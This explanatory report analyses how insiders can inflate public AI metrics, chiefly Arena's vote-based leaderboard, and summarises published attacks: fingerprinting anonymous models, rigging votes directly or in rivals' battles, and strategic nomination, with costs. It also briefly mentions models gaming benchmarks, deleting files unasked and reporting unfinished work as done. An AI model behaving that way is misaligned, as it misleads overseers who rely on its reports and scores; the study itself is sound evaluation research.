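# How insiders can inflate the public numbers used to judge AI systems

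## How public numbers about AI systems are made and who relies on them

A visible metric is a public number that people use to judge an AI system, such as its place on a leaderboard, its share of users' votes or the number of people who use it each week. These numbers matter because few outsiders can properly test an AI system themselves. Many companies now sell large language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, and often release new versions. A buyer, journalist or official who wants to know which model is good, popular or safe usually starts from a figure that somebody else produced.

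Public numbers about AI systems often come from organisations with a stake in them. A provider, the company that builds a model, counts its own users and revenue. A platform operator, the organisation that runs a ranking, decides how votes determine each model's place. A visible metric becomes an oversight signal when someone outside these companies uses it to decide whether to trust, buy, fund, restrict or investigate an AI system. An insider who can change the metric may then be able to influence that decision.

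The best-known ranking belongs to Arena, a website where users compare two anonymous models' answers and vote. It opened in April 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and was later renamed LMArena, then Arena in January 2026. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a critical study of the site, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) called it the go-to leaderboard for ranking the most capable AI systems.

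### From a prompt to a rank

In each battle, a user types a request, say for a cover letter or for help with a faulty spreadsheet formula. Arena draws two models at random and shows their answers side by side without names. The user votes and only then learns which models wrote them. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the ranking includes only votes that users cast before the names appear, and the site draws a new pair after every vote, even within the same chat. Users may vote as often as they like. They can also pick two models by name to compare, but those votes do not affect the public ranking.

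Some of the models in these battles are unreleased versions that providers give Arena while still developing them. These models appear under code names. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5 appeared as "summit" before its release. A code-named model reaches the public leaderboard, under its official name, only if the provider chooses to release it and it meets Arena's policy.

Arena then fits a score to each model from the accumulated votes and sorts the models by score. LMArena has released the code for this step as a package called Arena-Rank, which anyone can run on the votes the company has published. But Arena publishes only a portion of its votes, so outsiders cannot check the leaderboard itself this way.

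### The score

The fitting method dates from 1952 and carries the names of the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. It gives every model a single strength, R, and assumes that the chance of model j beating model k depends only on the two strengths. Hays, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*, write it this way:

P(j beats k) = exp(R_j) / (exp(R_j) + exp(R_k))

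Nobody observes the strengths directly, so the software estimates them by finding the set of strengths that makes the recorded votes most probable. This is called maximum likelihood estimation. Adding the same constant to every R leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so only differences between scores are meaningful, and a score of 1500 can be interpreted only by comparing it with other models' scores.

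Because the zero point and the unit are free, leaderboards borrow the convention of chess ratings, in which a lead of 400 points stands for odds of ten to one. One unit of R then equals 400/ln 10, or about 174 points, and for a lead of d points the formula becomes:

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A model with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of its battles against the weaker model, since 1/(1 + 10^−0.25) is about 0.64. The same formula can convert a win rate into a lead. Hays and colleagues reported in March 2026 that the first-ranked model on Arena won only 58% of the time against the twentieth, which corresponds to a lead of 400 × log10(0.58/0.42), or about 56 points.

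By late 2026 the scores at the top of the table looked even closer. The 23 November edition of *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly digest of Arena's rankings from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, listed the first model at 1527 points and the eighteenth at 1490. The models in seventh to tenth place were within 2 points of one another.

| Lead in points | Expected share of battles won | Where a gap of this size occurred |
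|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50.3% | 7th over 10th, November 2026 |
| 7 | 51.0% | 1st over 2nd, November 2026 |
| 37 | 55.3% | 1st over 18th, November 2026 |
| 56 | 58% | 1st over 20th, March 2026 |
| 100 | 64% | |
| 400 | 90.9% | |

The statistical model also fits all the scores together, so votes in battles between two AI models can change the standing of a third that took no part in them. Suppose A beats B in 64 of 100 battles and B beats C in 64 of 100. The fit puts A 100 points above B and B 100 above C, which predicts that A will beat C 76 times in 100. If A and C do meet 100 times and A wins only 70, no set of scores can match all three results, so the software computes compromise scores that shift every gap a little.

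News reports often call these numbers Elo scores, after the chess system, which updates a player's rating game by game. Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil (2024) explain in *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* that a score updated this way follows change but never converges on a true value, even where one exists. A score fitted to the whole batch of votes does converge, but adapts less when the mix of votes changes. Arena switched to the batch method in December 2023.

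The University of Michigan's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025) found that Bradley-Terry rankings were accurate only when comparisons were spread evenly across models, and that a new model with few comparisons could look stronger than it was. Arena has since added a reweighting step to its code for models with fewer comparisons, and it keeps new models off the ranking until they have enough votes.

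### Why small gaps make ranks easy to move

Every score is an estimate from a limited number of votes, so Arena publishes a 95% confidence interval beside it. If Arena collected a new set of votes many times and computed an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true score. On 7 September 2026, IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026) listed the leading model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, at 1507 ±5 from 27,189 votes, and the runner-up, Claude Opus 4.6, at 1505 ±4 from 72,099 votes.

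Such margins can be roughly calculated from the number of votes. With n votes and a win rate near one half, the 95% margin on the win rate is about 0.98/√n. For 27,189 votes, that is 0.6 of a percentage point, or about 4 points of score. The published interval is slightly wider, as expected when the opponents' scores are also estimates. Halving the margin takes four times as many votes. There are far fewer votes between any two particular models than a model receives in total, and Hays and colleagues put the number at tens to hundreds per pair. A hundred battles between two equal models leave a margin of about 10 percentage points either way, or about 70 points of score, which is more than the gap between first and twentieth place in March.

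Telling apart two models that truly differ by 2 points would take well over 100,000 votes from their own battles alone. Arena still gives each model a unique "raw rank" by score, and prints the uncertainty next to it as a "rank spread". The best rank in the spread is one plus the number of models whose intervals lie entirely above the model's own. The worst is one plus the number of other models whose upper limit exceeds the model's lower limit. In the September table, the runner-up's interval ran from 1501 to 1509 and the leader's from 1502 to 1512. These intervals overlap, so the runner-up's best possible rank was first and the leader's worst was second or lower.

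Readers who look only at the raw rank miss this, and the rank can change a lot when the score barely changes. Claude Opus 4.6 was second in September with 1505 points. In late November it had 1503 points and was eighth, largely because newer models had come in above it. Because the scores are so close together, it is also easy to change a model's rank deliberately. By the rough arithmetic above, switching the winner in about 80 of a model's 27,189 battles would shift its score by 2 points, and in the November table 2 points separated tenth place from seventh.

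The interval reflects only random sampling error. It doesn't account for dishonest votes or for a label that names a different model from the one in the battle, so a manipulated score can have an interval as narrow as a sound score's.

### Other public counts

Rankings are only one kind of public metric. Hosting sites count downloads of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone may download and run, but a script that fetches the same files every night can raise the count without adding a user. Programmers on the code-sharing site GitHub bookmark projects with stars, and people treat the number of stars as a measure of popularity. Active users are the people or accounts that used a product at least once in a day, week or month, and the provider normally decides what counts as use. Tokens served is a measure of volume, where a token is a fragment of text, often a short word. One automated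 agent can use as many tokens as a crowd of people chatting.

The revenue run rate is a projection that scales income from a recent short period, often a month, up to a year. It can overstate the yearly income of a company whose customers buy in bursts. Usually only the provider holds the records behind its user numbers and revenue, whereas an arena at least collects its votes on a site the provider does not run.

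### Who uses the numbers

The strongest evidence of reliance is for the providers, because they pay for evaluations. Arena's income comes from companies that buy evaluations of their models, and by mid-2026 it had reached an annual rate of $100 million. These companies are buying detailed feedback, not a place on the leaderboard, but they would be unlikely to spend so much on Arena's votes if they thought the votes did not matter. Providers also care about their public standing. Hays and colleagues cite a post from Alibaba Cloud, part of the Chinese group that makes the Qwen models, as a sign that technology companies treat arena results as a credible signal of quality.

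The press reports the ranking much like a league table. IT之家 covers it every week, listing the places each Chinese model has gained or lost. It warns in its notes that the scores reflect users' preferences and that gaps within the margin of error count as ties, but the same articles lead with ranks. The November edition reported that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro had "fallen" five places to 29th with 1482 points, when the model in 22nd place had 1488.

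The evidence that investors rely on arena rankings is mostly assertion rather than measurement. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, wrote that investors were judging billions of dollars of investment on the site's scores. Willison is a programmer whose blog is widely read in the field, and the claim is plausible, but no count supports it. Hays and colleagues also list investors and consumers among those who find arena rankings credible, and they describe organisations using such comparisons to decide what to procure. These sources don't establish how many contracts or funding rounds depended on a rank, but they do show that people in the industry expect ranks to matter, which is enough to give a provider a motive to inflate its rank.

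There is little public evidence that arena rankings guide officials' decisions. Officials do rely on user counts, since the European Union's Digital Services Act imposes its heaviest duties on online platforms and search engines above a set number of monthly users.

### Arena as a business

The public site gives visitors free access to leading models, and in exchange they supply prompts and votes. Arena pays for access to many of these models. It sells what it learns from the prompts and votes through AI Evaluations, a service it launched in September 2025 for model developers and other companies. Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, describes the pricing as consumption-based, meaning customers pay for the volume of battles, votes and prompts their evaluations use. Arena therefore earns money from companies it ranks, and this conflict of interest affects what a platform operator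 might be tempted to change.

LMArena has grown quickly since it became an independent company in April 2025. It raised $100 million the next month and another $150 million in January 2026, at a valuation of $1.7 billion. That was triple its valuation seven months before, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI evaluation startup LMArena raises $150M at $1.7B valuation* (2026). In January its annualised revenue was about $30 million. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, reported a run rate of $100 million in June, but also that the company's chief executive acknowledged this income depends on how much customers use the service and does not recur automatically. If the big developers tested less for a few months, the figure would drop.

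On 8 October 2026 Arena announced that it had raised a further $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion. According to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), Arena argued that fixed tests stop working once a model can tell it is being tested, and that the world needs a neutral third party to check whether AI is safe in actual use. Arena said it was beginning to take on that role.

### From preference to safety

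Arena introduced the Alignment Index alongside its new funding. HedgeCo's *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) describes the index as a measure of how AI can deviate from human values in real-world use. In practice it covers three kinds of misbehaviour: taking actions the user did not ask for, such as deleting files when asked to tidy them; attributing a statement or fact to the wrong source; and reporting that a job is finished when it is not, which Arena calls deceptive completion. Several OpenAI models ranked near the top of the preliminary list, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 sixth and Claude Fable ninth.

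This changes what the company's numbers are used for. A vote between two cover letters shows which one people liked, but a bank or a ministry can use a score for unauthorised actions to decide whether to give a model access to its systems. A provider that inflated such a score would be hiding a hazard from them.

Behaviour of this kind shows up in long working sessions more than in a pair of answers, and Arena had already begun to rank models from sessions. Its Agent Arena covers agents, models that use tools such as a command line or a web browser to carry out tasks. Arena assigns a model to each session at random and records what happens; in one week it logged 160,480 tasks. The first version of the ranking, which Arena revised in November 2026, drew on five signals:

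- whether the user marked the task a success
- whether praise outnumbered complaints in the user's messages
- whether the agent carried out corrections to the user's satisfaction
- how quickly it recovered from a failed command
- whether it tried to call a tool that does not exist

For each signal, a model's score is the average outcome in sessions assigned that model, minus the average that would result if every model were equally likely. Because models are assigned at random, a difference in outcomes should come from the model, not from the kind of user who prefers it. Arena gives a 95% interval for each estimate, as it does for votes.

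The random assignment is a strength, but the underlying data is harder for an outsider to check than votes are. A vote is a click by the user, while a person or program has to judge from the transcript whether a message counts as a complaint, and Arena does not release full conversation logs.

Other safety rankings followed within weeks. On 1 December the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis launched an index of how reliably models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. It combines four public tests with one of the firm's own. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) names users and decision-makers as the index's intended audience.

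Two days later Arena published a safety ranking of agents, which 凤凰网's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026) describes. From 180,000 real conversations, Arena picked 735 requests that a model should refuse, including cyberattacks, fraud and invasions of privacy. It gave each request to 15 open-weight models, five times each, in a sandbox cut off from the internet, and had other models grade the results. The models complied in about 15% of runs on average, with rates ranging from 3.6% for Inkling 2 Small, made by the American company Thinking Machines, to 44.2% for MiniMax's M3.1 Flash.

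Counting a request as a failure if the model complies at least once in five attempts raises the average for the same runs to 28.8% and the figure for M3.1 Flash to 68.3%. Both ways of counting are defensible, but this one is closer to what a patient attacker would meet. Arena labelled the ranking a preview. The ranking leaves out closed commercial models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini, which Arena plans to put through the same test next.

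## What counts as insider inflation, and when it defeats oversight

A company can improve its place in a ranking by building a better model, by tuning the model to suit the test or by tampering with the count. Rankings are supposed to encourage better models, so a definition of inflation has to separate real progress from the other two methods.

Inflation means raising a public metric in a way that doesn't improve what readers think it measures, without telling them. When a lower number is better, as with the share of harmful requests a model carries out, inflation means lowering it. The definition leaves out motive because outsiders can rarely establish why a company did something, though they can sometimes establish what it did and what it disclosed.

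The loosest phrase is "what readers take it to measure". Somebody might take first place on Arena to mean that a model gives sound medical advice, which the votes do not test. A fairer standard is what a reasonable reader would conclude from the number, its label and the operator's description. From an Arena score, that reader would conclude roughly that a broad range of users preferred the named model's answers without knowing which model produced them.

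An insider is anyone whose access or authority at a provider or platform operator lets them affect a visible metric in ways outsiders cannot see. Being on the payroll is neither necessary nor sufficient. A contractor who knows the code name and typical style of a company's next model has more power over Arena's ranking than an ordinary visitor, while a receptionist who has never heard the code name does not.

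### Four kinds of insider

| Insider | What they can see | What they can change |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | Its unreleased models and their code names, its own test results, its usage and revenue records | Which model it submits, which results it publishes, what it counts as a user |
| Platform operator | Every vote, what the site records about each voter, the models behind all code names | Which models meet and how often, which votes count, which models stay listed |
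| Employee or contractor acting alone | Whatever the job requires, such as a code name or a database of accounts | Their own votes, or the records they work with, without the employer's knowledge |
| Outside party with privileged access, such as an investor or funder | What a contract or board seat opens to them, such as unpublished results | Usually little directly, but they can press for a favourable decision or pass information on |

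Providers and platform operators can inflate a figure without forging anything, through ordinary business decisions such as which version to submit or how often to show it. When an employee acts alone, the employer may be deceived too. For example, a manager whose bonus depends on weekly users could loosen the filter that removes automated accounts, and the company would publish the inflated count in good faith.

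FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems that the research group Epoch AI keeps hidden, is one case involving an outside party with a special relationship. According to *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), Epoch AI disclosed that OpenAI had funded the benchmark only after OpenAI had announced its score. People therefore first judged the score without knowing that OpenAI had paid for the test, though this doesn't show that the score was too high.

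Investors are a more remote possibility, because owning shares does not let anyone alter a vote count. Cooley's *LMArena Secures $150 Million Series A* (2026), a notice from the law firm that advised the company, lists Andreessen Horowitz, Kleiner Perkins and Lightspeed among Arena's backers. *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* reports that the investment arms of Salesforce and Dell joined in October 2026. Both companies sell AI products. An investor becomes an insider only if a board seat, a contract or influence over managers gives it a way to affect the figure.

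### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

In the 1970s an economist and a psychologist each noticed that figures become less trustworthy once decisions depend on them. The economist, Charles Goodhart, was then at the Bank of England. In his memoir, *Whither Now?*, he describes finding a stable relationship between the amount of money people held, their incomes and interest rates. The Bank used his finding as one argument for lifting its controls on lending in 1971. Banks then competed hard for deposits, and some borrowers may have taken out loans just to redeposit the money at a profit. The Bank's preferred measure of money grew far faster than incomes and interest rates could explain, and the relationship broke down within a couple of years. A narrower measure, which the Bank had not chosen as its guide, continued to behave as before. Goodhart saw the same pattern in most developed countries,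 where the chosen measure almost always failed worst.

Goodhart's law began as a joke in a footnote to *Problems of Monetary Management* (Goodhart, 1984), a paper first given at a Sydney conference in 1975. As worded in *Goodhart's law* (Goodhart, 2018), it says that a pattern observed in statistics tends to break down "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The better-known version, that a measure stops being good when it becomes a target, is Marilyn Strathern's 1997 restatement. As Steele (1999) points out in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, the law concerns real relationships, not chance correlations, and these relationships depend on the institutions of the time. A leaderboard can therefore be a good guide in its early years and later stop being one.

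The psychologist Donald Campbell studied how governments evaluate their own programmes. In *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976), he proposed two "pessimistic laws". The more people use a quantitative indicator for social decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more likely it is to distort the process it is supposed to monitor.

Many of the examples in the paper, which a journal reprinted as Campbell (2011), involve insiders. Some American police departments were under pressure to solve a larger share of recorded crimes. Officers could raise the share by not writing down complaints they expected to leave unsolved, and this was hard to catch because nobody else kept a record of them. The pressure corrupted justice as well as the number, because a burglar could get a lighter sentence by confessing to more unsolved burglaries, probably including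 some he had not committed.

Campbell also compared Chicago's vote counts with its census. People trusted the census more, even though it had very few safeguards and the voting had elaborate ones. He thought they were right, because votes decided who got jobs, money and power, while politicians had until recently made little use of the census. By the same reasoning, Arena's votes were probably safer in 2023, when it was a university project, than they are now that companies spend $100 million a year on its evaluations.

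A metric can fail because people set out to deceive, as Campbell's police officers did, or without any such intent, as with Goodhart's bankers. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) sorts such failures into four types. In its model, a regulator cares about a goal, G, but can see only a metric, M, and accepts whatever scores above some threshold on M.

- Regressional: M is G plus noise, so the top scorers are partly the luckiest. If quality and luck vary equally across models, a model that scores 20 points above average is, on average, only 10 points better. This happens with any imperfect metric, even if everyone is honest.
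- Extremal: the link between M and G holds over the usual range and fails outside it, as when an instrument for measuring wind reads too low in a storm stronger than its makers planned for.
- Causal: the regulator's own action breaks the link. Someone who builds many windmills where the wind is strong may slow the wind.
- Adversarial: somebody else, with different goals, breaks the link.

Insider inflation is an adversarial failure. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher who changes pupils' grades. The failure is causal if the teacher is the regulator, but adversarial if the regulator is using the grades to judge the teacher. An arena operator that adjusts its own table is in the same position as the teacher being judged whenever a bank or a ministry relies on that table.

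Within this type, the closest match is what Manheim and Garrabrant call the cobra effect, after a story that the British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people began to breed them. The reward changes what the agent wants, from its original goal to that goal plus the regulator's metric:

new goal = G_agent + M_regulator

The agent then looks for the easiest way to raise M. Adding fake accounts to a user count raises M directly without changing G. Testing many variants and publishing the best one makes the regressional problem worse, because the provider selects for luck before the reader sees a score.

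### What falls outside the definition

Much adversarial behaviour is not insider inflation. *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann et al., 2026) describes ways to raise a model's ranking using only votes, well-chosen prompts and added models, all of which an arena may accept from people with no inside access. An enthusiast or a vote-seller could do the same damage to a ranking as an employee. The operator has good reason to investigate an outsider's attack, and the provider may be innocent, but when an insider is behind it, the people with the best evidence may be the ones responsible.

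Real improvement doesn't count as insider inflation, even when a company pursues it only to raise its score. Such a gain is unobjectionable if the score means what readers think it means. For example, *CodeReviewBench* (2026) presents a benchmark that judges automated code reviewers by whether programmers act on their suggestions. The paper concedes that the most sophisticated way to game the benchmark would be to make suggestions that programmers find worth acting on, which nobody could distinguish from making a better tool.

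Sometimes the model itself games the benchmark. IT之家 reported that in 2026 AI developers found their models could score highly by exploiting a benchmark's rules, without having the ability it was meant to measure. A company that publishes such a score unknowingly has made a mistake, but if it keeps publishing scores without a warning after its staff find out, it is inflating them.

Insider inflation is hardest to distinguish from overfitting, which means fitting a model so closely to one test that it does worse elsewhere than its score suggests. Overfitting can happen innocently. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes how developers who test a model, adjust it and test again gradually fit it to the benchmark, even if it never sees the questions in training. Training on material similar to the test can also raise scores substantially. When Singh and colleagues increased the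 share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on a test of Arena-like prompts rose from 23.5% to 49.9%.

Campbell describes the same problem in a school experiment in Texarkana. Private contractors taught struggling pupils and earned more if the pupils' test scores rose. The contractors taught the answers to questions on the final test. Most people considered this a scandal, but people were still arguing about whether it was acceptable to drill pupils on similar questions from other tests.

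AI developers have a similar disagreement. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) treats training on examples chosen to closely resemble the test as a form of gaming, with effects much like memorisation. The definition of inflation is narrower. A developer who trains on the test's own questions without disclosing it has inflated the score. A developer who tunes a model to please the kind of people who vote on Arena, then releases that same model, has not, because those voters really do prefer it and anyone can try it on other tasks. The definition doesn't clearly settle the case of developers who suspect that much of their gain is specific to the test but prefer not to check.

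### Four hard cases

Suppose a provider's employees use Arena at work and vote honestly for whichever answer they prefer. If they don't know which model is theirs, a few such votes are harmless. But people who helped build a model may prefer the kind of answer it gives, and they are likely to ask about the things it does well. Fleisig and colleagues show that honest votes can still raise a model's rank if the voter picks prompts in its strongest language.

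A small number of employees could raise their model's score. If the model with 27,189 battles in September's table wins about half of them, and employees prefer it 60% of the time, roughly 800 of their votes in its battles would raise its score by 2 points, which can be worth several places. Because Arena draws the pairs at random, the employees would have to vote in many more battles than that to meet their model 800 times. A provider that organised such an effort and told no one would be inflating its score, even if every vote was sincere, because readers assume the votes come from the general public.

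If a company makes its chatbot free for a month and its weekly users triple, announcing the increase is not inflation, because three times as many people did use it. It becomes inflation if the company presents the figure as evidence of how many people would pay, or counts people who never opened the chatbot but whose phones came with it installed.

Disclosure in small print is harder to judge. A provider might submit a variant tuned for pleasant conversation, release a different model under nearly the same name, and mention the difference in a footnote to its announcement. Meta's Llama 4 is the best-known dispute of this kind. Disclosure should count only if it reaches the people who rely on the number. Most of them see a name and a rank in a table or a news report and would miss a footnote on another page, so the score is still inflated. It would be enough to label the score clearly in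 the table with the variant's name and a note that the public cannot use it.

In the last case, a provider tests ten variants and publishes the best, along with the scores of all ten. The top score is still probably a lucky one, for the regressional reason, but this is not inflation, because readers can see how many attempts there were and discount the score. Singh and colleagues recommended nearly the same rule for Arena, that every result be published permanently, including those of private variants. If a news story quotes only the winning score, the fault lies with whoever left out the rest.

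### When inflation defeats oversight

The argument that inflation defeats oversight has three premises: overseers act on the number, insiders can raise it with little effort, and outsiders cannot tell when they have. If all three hold, inflation will lead overseers to wrong decisions. The argument is fairly weak for the metric that gets the most attention, Arena's ranking of chatbots by preference. It is much stronger for figures that one company calculates from records only it holds, especially if someone uses them to decide whether a system is safe enough.

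The best reason to doubt that overseers act on public numbers is that serious ones run their own tests. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines auditing as rigorous checking of a developer's safety and security claims by a third party with deep access to non-public information. An overseer with such an audit has little need for public leaderboard scores.

This objection is a good one when the overseer has the money, skills and legal right to look inside a company. It is weaker for a hospital or a small ministry, which may have none of these. Even a careful buyer cannot test every model on the market, so it has to draw up a shortlist, often from public rankings. Inflation can get a model onto that list, or push a better one off it, before any private testing begins.

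Some numbers are easier for insiders to change than others. *CodeReviewBench* argues that its scores are hard to manipulate because a cheat would have to change how thousands of independent programmers respond. That protects against someone who tries to influence the programmers, but it would not stop someone who runs the benchmark and can change which responses count.

The risk to a company's reputation, usually cited as a safeguard, deters cheating only if the chance of getting caught is high enough. That requires some means of detection. Arena has a lot to lose, since its paid service would be worth far less if customers thought the votes were rigged. But if inflating a figure is worth $1 million to a company and exposure would cost it $20 million, cheating pays whenever the chance of exposure is below 5%. The risk deters an employee acting alone even less, because the employee may collect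 the bonus while the company bears most of the disgrace.

Concern for reputation can also make the problem worse. Campbell (1969), in *Reforms as experiments*, observed that most administrators prefer to limit evaluations to those whose outcomes they can control, particularly when the outcomes are published. Overseers can have the same concern. Goodhart noted that authorities that have set a target may be lenient about manipulation they notice, because they want to claim success.

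Outsiders may be able to detect inflation by comparing several indicators, but in practice this depends on who produces them. If a model ranks second on Arena and thirtieth on several independent tests, outsiders have reason to ask why. Campbell assumed that using several imperfect indicators would help, though he acknowledged that another researcher doubted it. But a provider's user count, token volume and revenue run rate all come from the same company's records, so one decision could raise all three. Similarly, a variant tuned to please voters might do well on every site that ranks models by votes.

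Signals from separate organisations are a much better check. An outside evaluator uncovered the cheating in Texarkana, and the teachers' union monitored a later experiment in Seattle. The Texarkana evaluator could find the cheating because the test questions and lessons were both available to compare. The unrecorded police complaints left no similar evidence. User counts are closer to the police case, because outsiders usually have no second set of records to compare them with.

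A wrong rank on a chatbot leaderboard may do a buyer little harm. The models in seventh to tenth place in November were so evenly matched that a buyer misled about their order would have lost almost nothing in quality. The wrong rank mainly harms the provider that didn't inflate its model's score and lost publicity as a result.

Safety figures leave much less room for error. On Arena's December ranking of agents, the worst model complied with harmful requests about twelve times as often as the best. If an insider made the worst model look like the best, a company might give it access to tools it would otherwise withhold. By contrast, a company just above the European Union's user threshold for large online platforms has a reason to understate its number of users. This also endangers oversight, because a small change in the count can decide whether the heaviest legal duties apply.

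Inflated scores can also do harm without causing any particular wrong decision, as Campbell's second law describes. If they win customers and investment, honest competitors come under pressure to copy the methods to avoid losing ground. Singh and colleagues warn that relying too heavily on one leaderboard can lead developers to pursue higher scores without improving the technology.

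## Moving a ranking with votes, prompts and added models

Anyone can vote on Arena, including employees of the companies it ranks. The site guards against partisan voting mainly by hiding the models' names until after the vote, because someone who wants to help a particular model can do little without knowing which answers are from it. This protects the ranking much better against strangers than against the company that built the model.

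### Recognising a model by its answers

In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025) tested how well a stranger could identify the anonymous models. They collected answers from 22 models and trained simple classifiers to recognize one model's answers by their wording. With well-chosen questions, the classifiers were right more than 95% of the time for most of the models. Asking a model its name also worked, but Arena already discarded votes when a name appeared in an answer.

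Fleisig and colleagues had less success with ordinary questions from past Arena battles. The target model had written a quarter of the answers in their test, so random guesses would have been right 25% of the time. Their guesses were right more than 80% of the time for most open-weight models, but only about 40% to 50% of the time for three OpenAI models. Even 95% accuracy would be a problem for an outsider, because a given model appears in only one or two of every hundred battles. A classifier that wrongly flags 5% of the other battles will produce more false matches than correct ones.

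A company can identify its own model's answers without guessing. It can check an answer against a record of what the model writes for customers, or train the model to leave a hidden pattern in its text that only the company can detect. Huang and colleagues conclude that a company can promote its own model far more easily than it can promote or demote anyone else's.

### What a higher rank costs

Huang and colleagues then simulated the attack using about 1.7 million past votes from Arena. Their attacker voted for the target model whenever the classifier flagged it and otherwise did not vote. The simulation assumed that the classifier was wrong 5% of the time.

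| Move in the simulation | Votes for the model | Battles needed to cast them |
|---|---|---|
| 5th to 4th | 322 | 18,000 |
| 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

The attacker needs so many battles because Arena picks the models in each one. In the move from fifth to first, the attacker cast a vote in roughly one of every 66 battles. The total is too much work for one person without automation, but a thousand employees could do it with one battle each per working day for most of a year. The work is lighter just after a release, when Arena may show a new model more often to collect votes on it.

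Huang and colleagues put the price together from three parts:

cost = (number of accounts × cost per account) + (number of actions × cost per action) + cost of the classifier

On a site with no defences, an attacker needs only one account and each action costs almost nothing, so the classifier is the only significant expense. It costs an estimated $440 at most, or about $2.20 for each of 200 questions. An attack on Arena would have cost more, because the site already had bot protection, limits on how fast people could vote and some screening for malicious users. It was also adding logins and a CAPTCHA, a test meant to stop automated visitors.

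These defences hinder a stranger much more than an insider. Suppose Arena ignored votes on any question that someone had already used. A stranger would then need a new classifier for every battle, at $2.20 each, or about $450,000 for 206,000 battles. An owner that could recognise its model's answers to any question would pay none of this. A limit of 100 battles per account would force a stranger to obtain 2,060 accounts, while a large company's employees already have genuine accounts. Huang and colleagues concede that it is close to impossible to stop a well-funded attacker altogether, because the attacker could hire real people to vote.

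Their simulation used the 2024 rankings, and the leading models' scores have since moved closer together. About 160 extra votes would have raised the model that led in September 2026 by 2 points, and a 2-point gap can separate models several places apart. To encounter that model 160 times, voters would need about 24,000 battles if Arena drew evenly from 300 models.

### Votes on other models' battles

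The Bradley-Terry method fits all the scores together, so an attacker can avoid most of this waiting by voting in battles without the target. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) showed how to do this.

Suppose there are three models, and each pair has been compared 100 times. The fitting software looks for scores that predict how many wins each model actually had. When every pair has been compared equally often, the model with the most total wins gets the highest score.

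| | Honest votes | After four votes change |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 50–50 | 50–50 |
| A against C | 60–40 | 60–40 |
| B against C | 62–38 | 58–42 |
| Total wins for A | 110 | 110 |
| Total wins for B | 112 | 108 |

B leads on the honest votes. If four voters who preferred B to C vote for C instead, A takes first place, although nobody changed a vote in A's battles. On a real leaderboard, where some pairs meet more often than others, A's score can change too. Its wins over C count for more once C has a higher score, and its wins over B count for less because B's score has fallen.

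Min and colleagues tested this on about 1.7 million past votes covering 129 models. In one run, Microsoft's Phi-3-small rose 15 places over about 27,000 new votes. In another set of runs, a target that started 92nd gained 5 places with 5,000 votes, compared with at most 1 place when the attacker rigged only the target's own battles. With 50,000 votes, it gained about 22 places, compared with about 13 when only its own battles were rigged. The target still rose 5 or 6 places when the simulation never showed it at all.

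Min and colleagues write that hundreds of rigged votes can improve a model's ranking, but their large gains took thousands. They count every battle as a vote, so their 27,000 votes are comparable to Huang and colleagues' 206,000 battles rather than to the 3,127 votes. Those 27,000 votes moved a model in the lower half of the table, whereas Huang and colleagues moved one near the top. The method is also harder for the attacker, who has to recognise every model and not only the target. When the attacker could not identify the models in half of the battles, the gain fell from about 10 places to between 4 and 6.

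Later work supports this. In simulations in Cho and Kim's *InterPol* (2026), a developer who also voted against its model's competitors needed about 70% fewer battles than one who voted only for its own model. Rankings can be fragile even without false votes. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) found that removing 0.003% of the votes, or three in 100,000, could change the order, and that arenas for vision, web design and search were similarly fragile.

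### The Borda count

Election researchers have long known that the Borda count is open to manipulation. In this method, each voter ranks all the candidates. With three candidates, a first place earns three points, a second place two and a third place one, and the candidate with the most points wins. This produces the same order as ranking candidates by how often, on average, voters prefer them to the others. An earlier proof showed that Bradley-Terry scores implicitly produce this order too. Fleisig and colleagues built on that proof, reasoning that tactics that work against the Borda count should also work against AI leaderboards.

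A small election with five voters shows two of these tactics. Two voters support A and three support B.

| Situation | A's two supporters | B's three supporters | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only A and B stand | A, B | B, A | 7 | **8** | |
| C joins, and A's supporters like it second best | A, C, B | B, A, C | **12** | 11 | 7 |
| C stands, and everyone likes it least | A, B, C | B, A, C | 12 | **13** | 5 |
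| As above, but A's supporters put B last | A, C, B | B, A, C | **12** | 11 | 7 |

The first two rows show strategic nomination. B wins when only A and B compete, but A wins once C joins, even though none of the five voters has changed their preference between A and B. C helps A because A's supporters rank it between A and B, and B's supporters rank it last. The last two rows show strategic voting. A's supporters prefer B to C but vote as if they preferred C, which takes two points from B and makes A the winner.

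In an arena, each person votes on pairs of models rather than ranking them all, and the software combines the results. But a vote for a weak model over a strong rival has the same effect as putting B last, and adding a model that usually beats the rival but loses to the target has the same effect as adding C.

### Testing votes, prompts and added models

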